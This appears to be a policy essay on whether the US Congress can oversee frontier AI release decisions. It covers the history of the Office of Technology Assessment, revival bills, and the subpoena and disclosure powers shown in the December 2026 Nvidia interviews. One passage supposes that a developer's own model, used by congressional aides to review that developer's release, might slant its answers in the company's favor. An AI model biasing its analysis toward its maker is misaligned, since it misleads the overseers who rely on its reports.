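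Much of the money comes from philanthropists and, in some programmes, the technology industry. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for Horizon fellows in offices that worked on AI policy. Critics object that funders can gain influence this way. A funder could do so without instructing fellows, by choosing applicants who already shared its view of which risks matter and who would then help decide what a member asks. Training can have a similar effect. FAI also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that takes them to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

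Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

A better defence of the fellowships is that many offices would otherwise have no technical adviser and would rely on briefings from the companies. Members can allow for bias more easily in a fellow whose sponsor they know than in a lobbyist's talking points passed on by an untrained aide. But this defence is weakest when the sponsor has a stake in the decision. A committee that wants to question a developer about a release should not give the job to someone paid by that developer or a competitor.

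### Does more capacity change what a legislature does?

Reformers assume that a Congress with more experts would behave differently, and some of their evidence comes from studies of bills. According to the Brennan Center report, one study found that bills with research language were 2.2 times as likely as others to pass out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. Another found that bills referring to research methods were 32% more likely to become law. These are correlations, and the bills might have passed without the research, because a member who is serious about passing a bill probably works harder on both gathering evidence and finding votes. A better record of passing bills also doesn't show that a committee will question officials more effectively.

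*Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2016) compares the executive orders that presidents issued between 1905 and 2013 in periods when Congress had more and less capacity. Presidents issued fewer orders when the opposing party controlled Congress, but only in the periods of high capacity. They probably expected a well-resourced opposition to notice an order and respond to it.

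This result suggests that capacity matters mainly when Congress also has a political motive to use it. If so, extra experts would have changed little in 2026, when the president's party controlled Congress, but could matter much more from January 2027. However, Congress gained most of its capacity around the middle of the twentieth century, when much else about the presidency was also changing, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of staff. It also counts only formal orders, so it would miss the letter about Fable 5 and the requests that limited GPT-5.6. A president who feared a stronger Congress might issue fewer orders and make more informal requests. Bolton and Thrower studied only presidents, so their findings do not show how a developer would react.

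The best causal evidence that legislators use the information they are given comes from an experiment in a state legislature. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which bills each legislator would be briefed on. Legislators were more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. Because the briefings were assigned at random, legislators' existing interest in a subject cannot explain the difference.

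How far Zelizer's result applies to AI depends on the task. Challenging a president of one's own party or a large employer can be much riskier for a legislator than cosponsoring a bill. State legislators also tend to have fewer staff than members of Congress, so a briefing may give them more new information. The result supports giving members short, independent explanations of a test report before a hearing, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would then press a reluctant witness.

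Staff surveys can describe the shortage of expertise but cannot show what would happen if it ended. The Congressional Capacity Survey, which Furnas and colleagues discuss in the book *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), covered staff members' backgrounds, work and possible next jobs. In a separate 2016 survey, 81% of senior staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with their access. Staff at any institution might say the same. A finding in the Brennan Center report is more useful for AI. Even the most ideological staff trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. GAO's reading of a disputed test would therefore probably persuade more members than a friendly think tank's.

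### Lack of capacity or lack of will?

Kosar has another explanation for the shortage, which is that Congress sets the size and budget of its support agencies and has chosen to keep them small. Voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. On this view, the lack of experts results mainly from members' priorities, and hiring experts would not by itself make members want to use them.

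The 1995 cuts fit this explanation, and so does the House bill, which would shrink GAO while it is investigating the executive branch. The Senate committee's bill fits less well, since a committee controlled by the same party proposed more funding for GAO. Members who control a committee in one chamber may want oversight that their colleagues in the other do not.

Tasks that need no technical expertise can help show whether a lack of expertise is what limits congressional oversight. For example, a committee chair can request the text of the federal testing framework from the Commerce Department by letter, and try to subpoena it if the department refuses, without an engineer's help. Committees that demand documents and then fail to understand them lack capacity, but more engineers would not help committees that never make a serious demand.

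It is often hard to tell whether an individual oversight failure came from a lack of expertise or a lack of motivation. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a Boeing system of border sensors and cameras that did not work. Signs of trouble were visible by 2007, but Kornberg and Kinsella found no indication that anyone raised them in oversight. They blame a lack of expertise, but the record they describe is also consistent with members having little wish to criticize a border security project.

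The change of control in January 2027 will be a better test of whether Congress lacks the capacity or the will to oversee release decisions. Democrats will take over both chambers, probably with staff budgets still close to 2026 levels. If scrutiny increases sharply in the first months, before committees have had time to hire specialists, that would suggest the previous majority lacked the will. If demands for documents increase but the questions at hearings stay superficial, a lack of capacity is the more likely problem.

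A new majority gains resources as well as motive, so a change in party control won't be a clean experiment. Senate rules guarantee the minority only a third of a committee's staff money, according to the U.S. Senate's history of its staff, so a party that had the minimum could double its share by winning control. It would also gain the power to call hearings. Congress could learn more by assigning technical specialists to some committees at random and having outside experts grade all the committees' questions without knowing which committees had specialists. This would still measure only the quality of questions that members had already decided to ask.

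### Could AI tools make up for a small staff?

Caputo argues that AI could let Congress examine large agency records with much less work. Overseers who cannot judge a technical decision tend to check whether the agency followed the right procedure, and even that can be too much work. One recent change to an air-quality standard altered a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. In Caputo's proposal, AI tools would explain such material in plain terms and identify the assumptions behind the conclusion, so that staff could test the reasoning itself. The need may grow, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory.

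AI tools could help congressional aides scrutinize release decisions. An aide could give a language model OpenAI's one-page safety summary for Astra and the full system card, and ask for every negative result that appears only in the system card, such as UK AISI's finding on supply-chain attacks. The aide could also ask it to compare a new system card with the previous one and list the tests that the developer had dropped. The aide would then check each item against the original documents, which is much quicker than searching them by hand.

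That check still requires some expertise. A tool might report a capability score correctly but omit the fact that the testers had counted refusals as failures, and a reader unfamiliar with elicitation would not notice the omission. Caputo himself says that the tools would need testing for each field, continued monitoring and legal safeguards.

The tools can also only analyse documents that Congress has. Caputo's plan is designed for agencies that explain their decisions in a written record, and Commerce has published no such record for Fable 5. Committees could not put classified benchmarking results into an ordinary commercial chatbot.

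There is also a conflict of interest, because the developers under scrutiny make many of the best tools. A committee that used an OpenAI model to examine an OpenAI release would send its questions to the company's computers, and it could not easily rule out that the model's answers were biased in the company's favor. Using a competitor's model would replace one interested party with another. A committee could instead run a model with openly available weights on Congress's own machines, which would keep its questions private. But its staff would have to choose the model, test it on documents with known answers, and repeat the work whenever a better model came out.

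## What did the Office of Technology Assessment do, and would a successor work for AI?

From 1974 to 1995, Congress had an agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose only job was to study technology for legislators. It had about 200 people at its largest, including contractors, and cost about $22 million a year at the end.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment because members voting on space and weapons programmes relied largely on what they were told by the officials who wanted to run them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the 1972 debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

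### How the office worked

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could remove him early. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Executive departments had to give OTA the information it asked for. The Act did not allow OTA to run its own laboratories or test facilities.

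A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress could not request studies themselves, which kept the number of requests manageable but gave most members little personal reason to value the office.

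OTA's permanent staff then worked out the scope of the study with outside contractors. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 in the later years, too few to include a specialist on every subject from acid rain to nuclear waste, so OTA hired expertise for each project. It also convened advisory panels from industry, universities and elsewhere. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, told the Brennan Center that panels had to help produce an impartial assessment rather than simply argue for their members' interests. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes how outside experts reviewed the draft and how the finished assessment gave Congress several policy options. OTA deliberately did not recommend any of them.

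OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment generally took 18 months or longer, but OTA staff also testified and gave informal briefings, which could reach a committee much sooner.

### Missile defence and other disputes

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. The following April, OTA published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, a consultant, which sharply criticized the plan. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, the Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of what it called "numerous errors", and Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review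 the office. OTA's director had three outside analysts check the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage, a conservative think tank, objected that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

By then the board had already ordered a full assessment, which two committees had requested. It came out in September 1985, about a year and a half later, and covered more than whether the weapons would work. OTA argued that unless the two superpowers limited their defences, each would have a strong incentive to build more offensive missiles to get past the other's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. In a third report, in 1988, OTA warned of a significant probability that unreliable software would cause the system to suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time it was needed. Some newspapers took this to mean that failure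 was likely, and the heads of OTA and of the missile defence programme wrote a joint letter to correct them.

OTA gave members a technical analysis that did not come from the Pentagon, and it raised problems that the programme's own engineers had little reason to raise. The journalist Scott Shuger suggested that OTA might have "shot down" the whole plan (Shuger, in *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people*), but that probably gives it too much credit. The programme was still running four years after Carter's paper. The editorial *Catastrophic Failure*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the 1988 report only the latest sign of doubt among outsiders, so OTA's influence is hard to separate from that of other critics. The reports also did not persuade the programme's strongest supporters. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

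OTA's influence is easier to see where Congress had a narrow decision to make. When the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks, OTA concluded that the machines detected stress but could not reliably tell whether lying had caused it. Congress imposed a temporary moratorium while it considered the evidence. In 1980, Congress was considering whether to require manufacturers to put traceable chemical markers in explosives. OTA found that the markers could help investigators but raised real concerns about safety and cost, and Congress rejected the requirement. Manufacturers had wanted that result, but OTA gave members a reason for it that did not rely on the manufacturers' claims. Both examples come from The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the office, so they are probably among OTA's better moments.

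### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising smaller government, and they started by cutting Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, acknowledged OTA did good work but said CRS and GAO could do the same work.

The claim that GAO and CRS could do OTA's work was the weakest part of the case against OTA. Senator Daniel Inouye replied at the time that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. Later events supported him. Within seven years Congress was paying GAO to try out technology assessment, and GAO published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

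The complaint that OTA was slow was better founded. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's defenders replied that the reports stayed useful for years. After the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, members cited a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons. But this later usefulness did little to help a committee that had to vote before its report was ready.

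It is harder to judge whether OTA was partisan. A 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Even Heritage, in the paper attacking the missile defence work, judged OTA's quality controls about as careful as GAO's. The way studies were requested may have done more harm than bias in their content. Requests came from committee chairs, who belong to the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House for almost all of OTA's existence. OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, but this could not fully correct the imbalance in requests.

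Some Republicans tried to save a smaller version of OTA. Representative Amo Houghton proposed cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving its work to CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would damage CRS, and the transfer never happened. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* includes a simpler explanation from Robert Filner, a Democratic congressman and former history of science professor, who said that House Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and OTA "didn't have much political support". That lack of support is consistent with how few members could request work from OTA.

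### The plans for a successor

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act. In principle, it could reopen the office by appropriating money and then appointing a new board, which would choose a director. Members have tried to reopen it in nearly every Congress since 2001. The House approved $6 million for fiscal 2020, but the final budget did not include it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats endorsed a request for the same amount for fiscal 2026 (Capitol Hill Citizen (2025)). OTA still had no funding when the latest revival bill appeared in October 2026.

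That bill, H.R. 10946, has four Democratic sponsors, led by Mark Takano, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and keep the board for major assessments. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* explains that any member or committee could also request technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 calendar days. The board would have to divide formal assessments evenly between the parties' requests as far as practicable, and publish yearly figures on whose requests the office had completed. Scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutes could join the office for up to a year. These changes address the complaints that OTA was slow and mainly served committee chairs.

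The bill provides no funding, however, and Takano introduced it on 29 October, with about two months left in the congressional calendar, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Takano's party, the Democrats, will then control both chambers, which should make a hearing easier to get but does not guarantee funding. Democrats also controlled Congress in 2021 and 2022 and did not reopen the office.

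Another option is to build on GAO's existing science team. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), that would make the team a permanent office in law. The commission also called for more money and invited members of Congress to sponsor the bill. This plan would be the quickest to carry out because the staff are already there. But they also work on GAO's audits, and people interviewed for a 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration worried that audits would take priority over assessments. Cuts aimed at the rest of GAO, such as the one in the House committee's bill for 2027, could still affect the team too.

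The same commission has drafted a plan for a small advisory service. Under its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would answer questions from members, lend staff to committees and help them recruit specialists. Federal agencies would have to give the advisor information on request unless a law prohibited it. The plan follows the 2019 study, which found that Congress needed help using the advice it already received.

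The draft has two weaknesses for AI. The advisor would have to come from CRS or GAO's science team. This requirement would exclude most people who have built tests for frontier models, though the advisor could hire some of them. The office would also hold monthly briefings with "contributions from leaders in technology industries". If those leaders included executives of the companies under scrutiny, the briefings could leave Congress dependent on industry for advice, a problem that an independent advisor is supposed to reduce.

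### What would it cost?

OTA's final budget is worth about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who co-wrote a 2018 paper calling for OTA's return, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. That is about 1.4% of what Congress spends on the legislative branch, and half of what the House committee's bill would cut from GAO.

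The usual request of $6 million would pay for a much smaller office. OTA cost about $225,000 per employee in today's money. At that rate, $6 million would support about 27 people, and engineers who can evaluate frontier models would cost more. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress sent one question a year, each employee would have about 20 to answer before starting any long studies. An office of that size could handle AI only if it did little else. Congress could increase the budget later, but until then the office would find it difficult to keep a promise to reply to every member within 14 days.

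### Too slow for a release, useful for the rules

A committee that requested a typical OTA study when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 would have received the report in about December 2027. Seventeen days after the launch, OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6, and by December 2026 it had also released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Process | Length |
|---|---|
| Typical full OTA assessment | 18 months or more |
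| Government access to a model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6's restricted preview | 13 days |
| Deadline for technical help under H.R. 10946 | 14 days |

Some assessments can be done faster. Germany's parliament, which kept its equivalent of OTA, had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. But even six months would have been far too long for any decision about an individual model in 2026.

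The 14-day deadline in H.R. 10946 would have been only a little better. If a committee had asked about the Fable controls on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the government's directive, the answer would have been due on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls. If a committee had asked about GPT-5.6 when the preview began, the answer would have been due the day after general release.

Long assessments would still be useful for questions that outlast any one model. Congress could ask how testers should score cheating, how much testing of safeguards is enough, or whether export controls make sense for a service that people use over the internet, and then apply the answers to many releases. Polygraph and explosives technology changed little while OTA studied it, but an assessment of AI would need regular updates and would have to separate findings about particular models from conclusions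 about how to test them.

### What a rapid-response unit would need

Working quickly would not help the unit much if it had nothing to examine. Since officials have no duty to notify Congress of a review, the unit might learn of a decision only when the public did. It would need notice at the start of a government review, and the test results as they came in. The 1972 Act requires departments to give OTA information, and that duty would apply to a revived office, but the Act places no similar duty on developers. The board could try to subpoena them, but if all its members voted, it would need support from both parties, and getting that support might take longer than the review.

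A rapid-response unit would also have to employ its specialists before a request arrived, whereas OTA could spend months finding contractors and assembling a panel. The unit would need a few people who had built AI evaluations, with security clearances and somewhere secure to read classified results. Outside reviewers would need to declare conflicts of interest in advance. The one-year appointments in H.R. 10946 could bring in recent experience, but people on leave from developers would have the same conflict of interest as industry-funded fellows, and relying on them would add to staff turnover.

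A useful first reply might be two pages long and sent within three days. In it, the unit would tell the committee which results came from outside the company, whether the safeguards were on, where testers disagreed and what evidence was missing. The unit could send a fuller version within two weeks and publish corrections as more results arrived. To have time for this, it would need to put questions about an active release decision ahead of routine requests.

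The main risk is that short, fast papers would lack the review and political backing that protected OTA's longer studies. Heritage was most concerned about work that the board had not requested or reviewed, and the 14-day replies in H.R. 10946 would not need the board's approval. An error in one of them could damage the whole office, especially if it helped one party criticise a release that the other supported. The board could reduce that risk by approving the unit's methods in advance and requiring it to send every reply about a release to both parties at the same time. It should not have to approve each reply, because a divided board could then delay an answer until the model was on sale.

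## What can Congress compel developers and the executive to disclose?

Congress has strong legal powers to demand information, which committees use when informal requests fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), informal staff contacts and voluntary answers make up most of a congressional investigation, though the public rarely sees them.

Congress's formal powers work better against a developer than against the executive. An official can invoke executive privilege, and the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute an official for refusing to comply, answers to the president. A developer has neither advantage, so Congress could probably force OpenAI to hand over a test report more easily than it could force the Commerce Department to hand over its copy.

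| Tool | Who can use it | Against whom | Rough time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Anyone | Days to weeks | The recipient ignores it or answers in part |
| Briefing | Any member, by request | Anyone willing | Days to weeks | The speaker chooses what to present |
| Hearing | Committee chairs | Officials and private witnesses | Weeks | Witnesses outlast short turns of questions |
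| Transcribed interview | Committees | Willing witnesses | Weeks | The witness declines or cannot remember |
| Subpoena | Committees, often the chair alone | Officials, companies, individuals | Days to issue, weeks or months for an answer | The recipient refuses |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Anyone who defies a subpoena | Months, or years in court | Prosecutors decline to act |
| Mandatory report | Both chambers, by law | Agencies, or companies if the law covers them | Often a year or more to enact | The report comes late or reveals little |
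| Condition on spending | Both chambers, by law | Agencies | The yearly budget cycle | The president vetoes the bill |
| Confirmation | The Senate | Nominees | Only when a post is open | Sitting officials are out of reach |

### Letters, hearings and interviews

Nobody has a general legal duty to answer a letter from a member of Congress. But the member can use the letter to ask the recipient to preserve records, and a committee can later compare any written answer with testimony. A wilfully false answer can be a crime even if it isn't given under oath. However, the law covers investigations under a committee's authority, so it may not cover a lie told to one member acting alone.

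Briefings suit technical evidence because an engineer can explain a test and take follow-up questions. However, they often leave no transcript. A hearing creates a public record, but each member gets only a few minutes to ask questions.

In a transcribed interview, members or staff can question one willing witness in private for hours. A deposition is compulsory, and committee lawyers can take it under oath with no member in the room. The House's standing rules give the power to take depositions only to its Oversight Committee. For the Congress that ends in January 2027, the House extended it to the Intelligence Committee and every other standing committee except Rules. That extension will lapse unless the new House renews it. Officials cannot bring their agency's lawyers to a House deposition. The executive branch argues that this rule is unconstitutional because it weakens the president's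 control over privileged information.

### The Nvidia interviews

In the first days of December 2026, Congress used several of these tools on Nvidia, in a case about computer chips rather than a model release. Members wanted to know how the company's advanced AI chips had reached China despite export controls. They also asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of the chips. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

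On 1 December, Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Only four members took part: the chairs and ranking members (the senior members of the minority party) of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of Foreign Affairs, said Huang's most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Huang disclosed that he had regularly deleted messages, including some with the president, and that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony. The committees obtained the White House memo.

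The next day the same members questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine and a half hours. Mast said Teter contradicted Huang in several places, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, but Teter had said it wasn't really him. Long, separate interviews are a good way to expose such conflicts, but until the committees release the transcripts, the public has only the members' accounts.

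Huang then testified at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the Commerce Department had not stopped the chips.

The House Intelligence Committee had planned to join the closed interviews, but its chairman, Rick Crawford, withdrew it the day before. His committee's spokesperson said this would make the best use of limited time, according to The New Republic's *Republicans Block Key Intelligence Leaders From Jensen Huang Hearing*. Crawford wanted to pursue the matter in a classified setting, and told Punchbowl News that he would worry about members hinting at classified knowledge in an unclassified one. Jim Himes,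 the committee's ranking Democrat, replied that members who received regular intelligence briefings were the best placed to ask how the chips had got through. Some Republicans were unhappy too. Ann Wagner called the committee's absence "disgraceful", though she expected a classified hearing later, according to *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*.

Crawford's concern about secrecy was reasonable, but his solution meant that the people who had read the intelligence were not the ones asking the questions. Himes met Huang for 45 minutes on 2 December, at Huang's request, and Crawford's office called the meeting "inappropriate" (CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee*). As a member of the minority, Himes could not have compelled Huang to come.

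### What a subpoena can demand

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. In most House committees the chair can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without the ranking member's consent. Chairs of other Senate committees generally need that consent or a committee vote.

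The Constitution does not mention a congressional power to compel disclosure, but the Supreme Court upheld one in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating how the Justice Department had been run under Harry Daugherty, a former attorney general, and had ordered the arrest of his brother Mally, an Ohio banker who refused to testify. The Court held that the power to legislate includes the power to inquire and to enforce an inquiry. The Senate did not need to have a bill in mind, as long as the information could help it write one. Mally Daugherty was a private citizen, so the case supports subpoenas to developers as well as to officials.

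*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a union organiser, told a House committee about his own past but would not name people who he believed had left the Communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating, so he could not tell whether its questions were relevant. The Court also said that Congress may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. A committee that wants to ask why a particular engineer objected to a release should therefore first put the purpose of its inquiry in writing.

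A committee must also stay within its jurisdiction and follow its own rules. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a committee authorized to investigate "lobbying activities" lost because the Court read the phrase to cover only direct approaches to Congress. Investigations of release decisions are vulnerable to similar challenges because several committees share the subject. In the House, for instance, the Science Committee oversees CAISI's parent agency, Foreign Affairs handles export controls, and Intelligence covers the NSA.

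In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed President Donald Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court told lower courts to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether it had asked for more than it needed, how well it had explained its legislative purpose, and how heavily the demand would burden the president. A subpoena for a developer's test results would not normally raise these questions, but one for its chief executive's private messages with the president might.

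The recipient of a congressional subpoena generally cannot sue to block it, and must instead refuse to comply and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce it. Courts are more willing to hear an early challenge when a committee demands someone's records from a third party, as in *Mazars*. If a committee subpoenaed METR for its confidential findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI might be able to sue METR to stop it from complying, even though OpenAI generally could not sue to block a subpoena to itself for the same findings.

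### When someone refuses

An 1857 law makes defying a congressional subpoena a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The House or Senate votes to hold the person in contempt and sends the case to federal prosecutors. The executive claims discretion over whether to prosecute, and the Congressional Research Service sees no credible threat of prosecution against an official who refuses to comply on the sitting president's orders. The House first cited a cabinet-level official for contempt in the early 1980s, when Anne Gorsuch, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, withheld subpoenaed documents (GPO's *Contempt* (2003)). The Justice Department did not prosecute her.

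A technology executive has less protection, but a committee still could not count on a prosecution. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after his resignation in November, and Trump's Justice Department might be reluctant to charge Huang. Criminal contempt also punishes the refusal to comply without necessarily producing the documents.

A civil lawsuit can enforce a congressional subpoena, because a court can order the recipient to comply. A statute lets the federal trial court in Washington hear such suits by the Senate, except against officials who claim a governmental privilege. The Senate used it against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage. A subcommittee subpoenaed his company's documents in October 2015 and won a court order in August 2016. The House has no such statute. It subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April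 2019 and sued to enforce the subpoena. He gave a closed interview in June 2021 after a settlement. Before the settlement, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the House had standing to sue but left open whether any law authorized the suit.

Each chamber can also arrest people itself, and can hold a witness until he complies or the current Congress ends. Neither chamber has done so since the 1930s. During the Watergate investigation, Senator Sam Ervin got some reluctant witnesses to cooperate by threatening to use this power.

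Congress can often obtain documents by threatening to hold officials in contempt, without carrying out the threat. In a 1990s investigation of the White House travel office, the administration turned over disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on contempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Accommodation and Contempt of Congress* (2023) describes two House committees that saw key documents after they negotiated conditions and threatened agency leaders with contempt. In one case, the FBI showed the Oversight Committee's leaders a form about a month after the committee had subpoenaed it.

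Garvey (2019), a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service, listed ways Congress could strengthen enforcement, including speeding up subpoena lawsuits, creating an independent office to prosecute contempt, and automatically withholding an agency's funds after a contempt vote. He warned that some of these may raise constitutional problems. Faster lawsuits would probably help most with AI, since delay leaves a court victory with little practical value.

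### Reports, money and confirmations

Congress can also require disclosure by law. Some laws require a report every year, and others after a particular event. The second kind would be more useful for release decisions. For example, a law could require notice to committees within days of Commerce restricting a model. But such a law has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and companies can lobby against it. Warren said at the Nvidia hearing that Huang had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill.

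Congress can use spending bills to penalise an agency for withholding information. The defence law passed in December 2025 held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the office gave committees unedited video of military strikes on boats. Congress could similarly restrict the budget of an office that withholds the testing framework. The president might veto the bill, but he would lose everything else in it. The penalty also has to affect the people who decide whether to disclose, and cutting CAISI's budget to punish Commerce would mostly hurt the testers.

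The Senate can demand documents or promises before it confirms a nominee. A single senator can slow a nomination, although a 2025 rule change lets the majority confirm many lower-level nominees in groups. The confirmation power gives the Senate little influence over Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, because it has already confirmed him, but it could still delay his deputies or a new NSA director.

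### What the minority can do

Members of the minority party can write letters, question witnesses and publish their own findings. They get as much time as the majority in House depositions. They can also file a resolution of inquiry, a House measure requesting facts from the executive. A committee must normally act on the resolution within 14 legislative days, though the majority can vote it down or suspend the deadline. Minority members cannot issue a subpoena or hold anyone in contempt without support from the majority party.

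A 1928 law, 5 U.S.C. 2954, appears to let small groups of committee members demand information from executive agencies. Under it, an agency "shall submit any information requested of it" by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, if the request relates to the committee's jurisdiction. The law does not apply to private companies, but it could cover the testing framework and results held by Commerce or another department.

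In July 2025, eight Senate Democrats used the provision to ask the Justice Department for its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Arnold & Porter's *Senate Democrats Invoke Rare Rule to Demand Epstein Files From DOJ* (2025). NOTUS, a Washington news site, called the provision "relatively untested" at the time. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said the letter was a formal use of legal power and "not a stunt" (Axios' *Democrats invoke rare Senate rule to force release of Epstein documents* (2025)). The department had produced nothing by the time the senators sent a second letter, which the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego published. Schumer later pressed Republicans to let the Senate sue for the files, because the minority could not authorise a lawsuit alone.

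Courts have not settled whether the members who make such a request can sue to enforce it. In 2017, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked for records of the government's lease of a Washington building to Trump's hotel business, and sued when the agency refused. The appeals court in Washington ruled in December 2020 that the members had standing to sue because they had suffered a personal injury. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to review that ruling, but the members dropped their lawsuit and the Court vacated the ruling. Until another group wins, an agency that ignores a request risks little beyond bad publicity.

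### Privilege, classified material and trade secrets

Executive privilege protects some communications with the president and some internal deliberations. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974) the Supreme Court recognised the privilege but held that the needs of a criminal trial could override it. Congress has found the privilege harder to overcome. The Senate committee investigating Watergate lost its case for Nixon's tapes the same year, because the appeals court found that it had not shown a critical need for them. For AI, the privilege is strongest for advice to the president on whether to restrict a model, and much weaker for test scores.

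Congress can still obtain classified documents, but classification limits who can read them and where. The law requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, so those committees have the best claim to information about the NSA's part of the testing process. Members of other committees may have to negotiate for access, and their staff may not get any.

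A developer may object that test results contain trade secrets. Courts have not accepted this as a reason to keep information from Congress, though it is a good reason to handle the results carefully. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee a company's confidential data on natural-gas reserves, and assumed that the subcommittee would protect the data. Officials may also raise weaker objections, such as a policy of removing junior employees' names, which matters if a committee wants to know who approved a release. POGO, a group that trains congressional staff in oversight, advises them to reply that an agency's policy does not bind Congress.

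The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the Fable 5 restrictions, shields licence applications, licensing decisions and related information from the public, but it does not authorise Commerce to withhold them from Congress. Commerce must give information it has obtained under the Act to any committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the ranking member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

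The minority could therefore have demanded some of the evidence on Fable 5 without a vote. The rule clearly covers what Anthropic or Amazon submitted to Commerce under the Act. The department might argue that the rule does not cover its own analysis, because it wrote that analysis rather than obtaining it.

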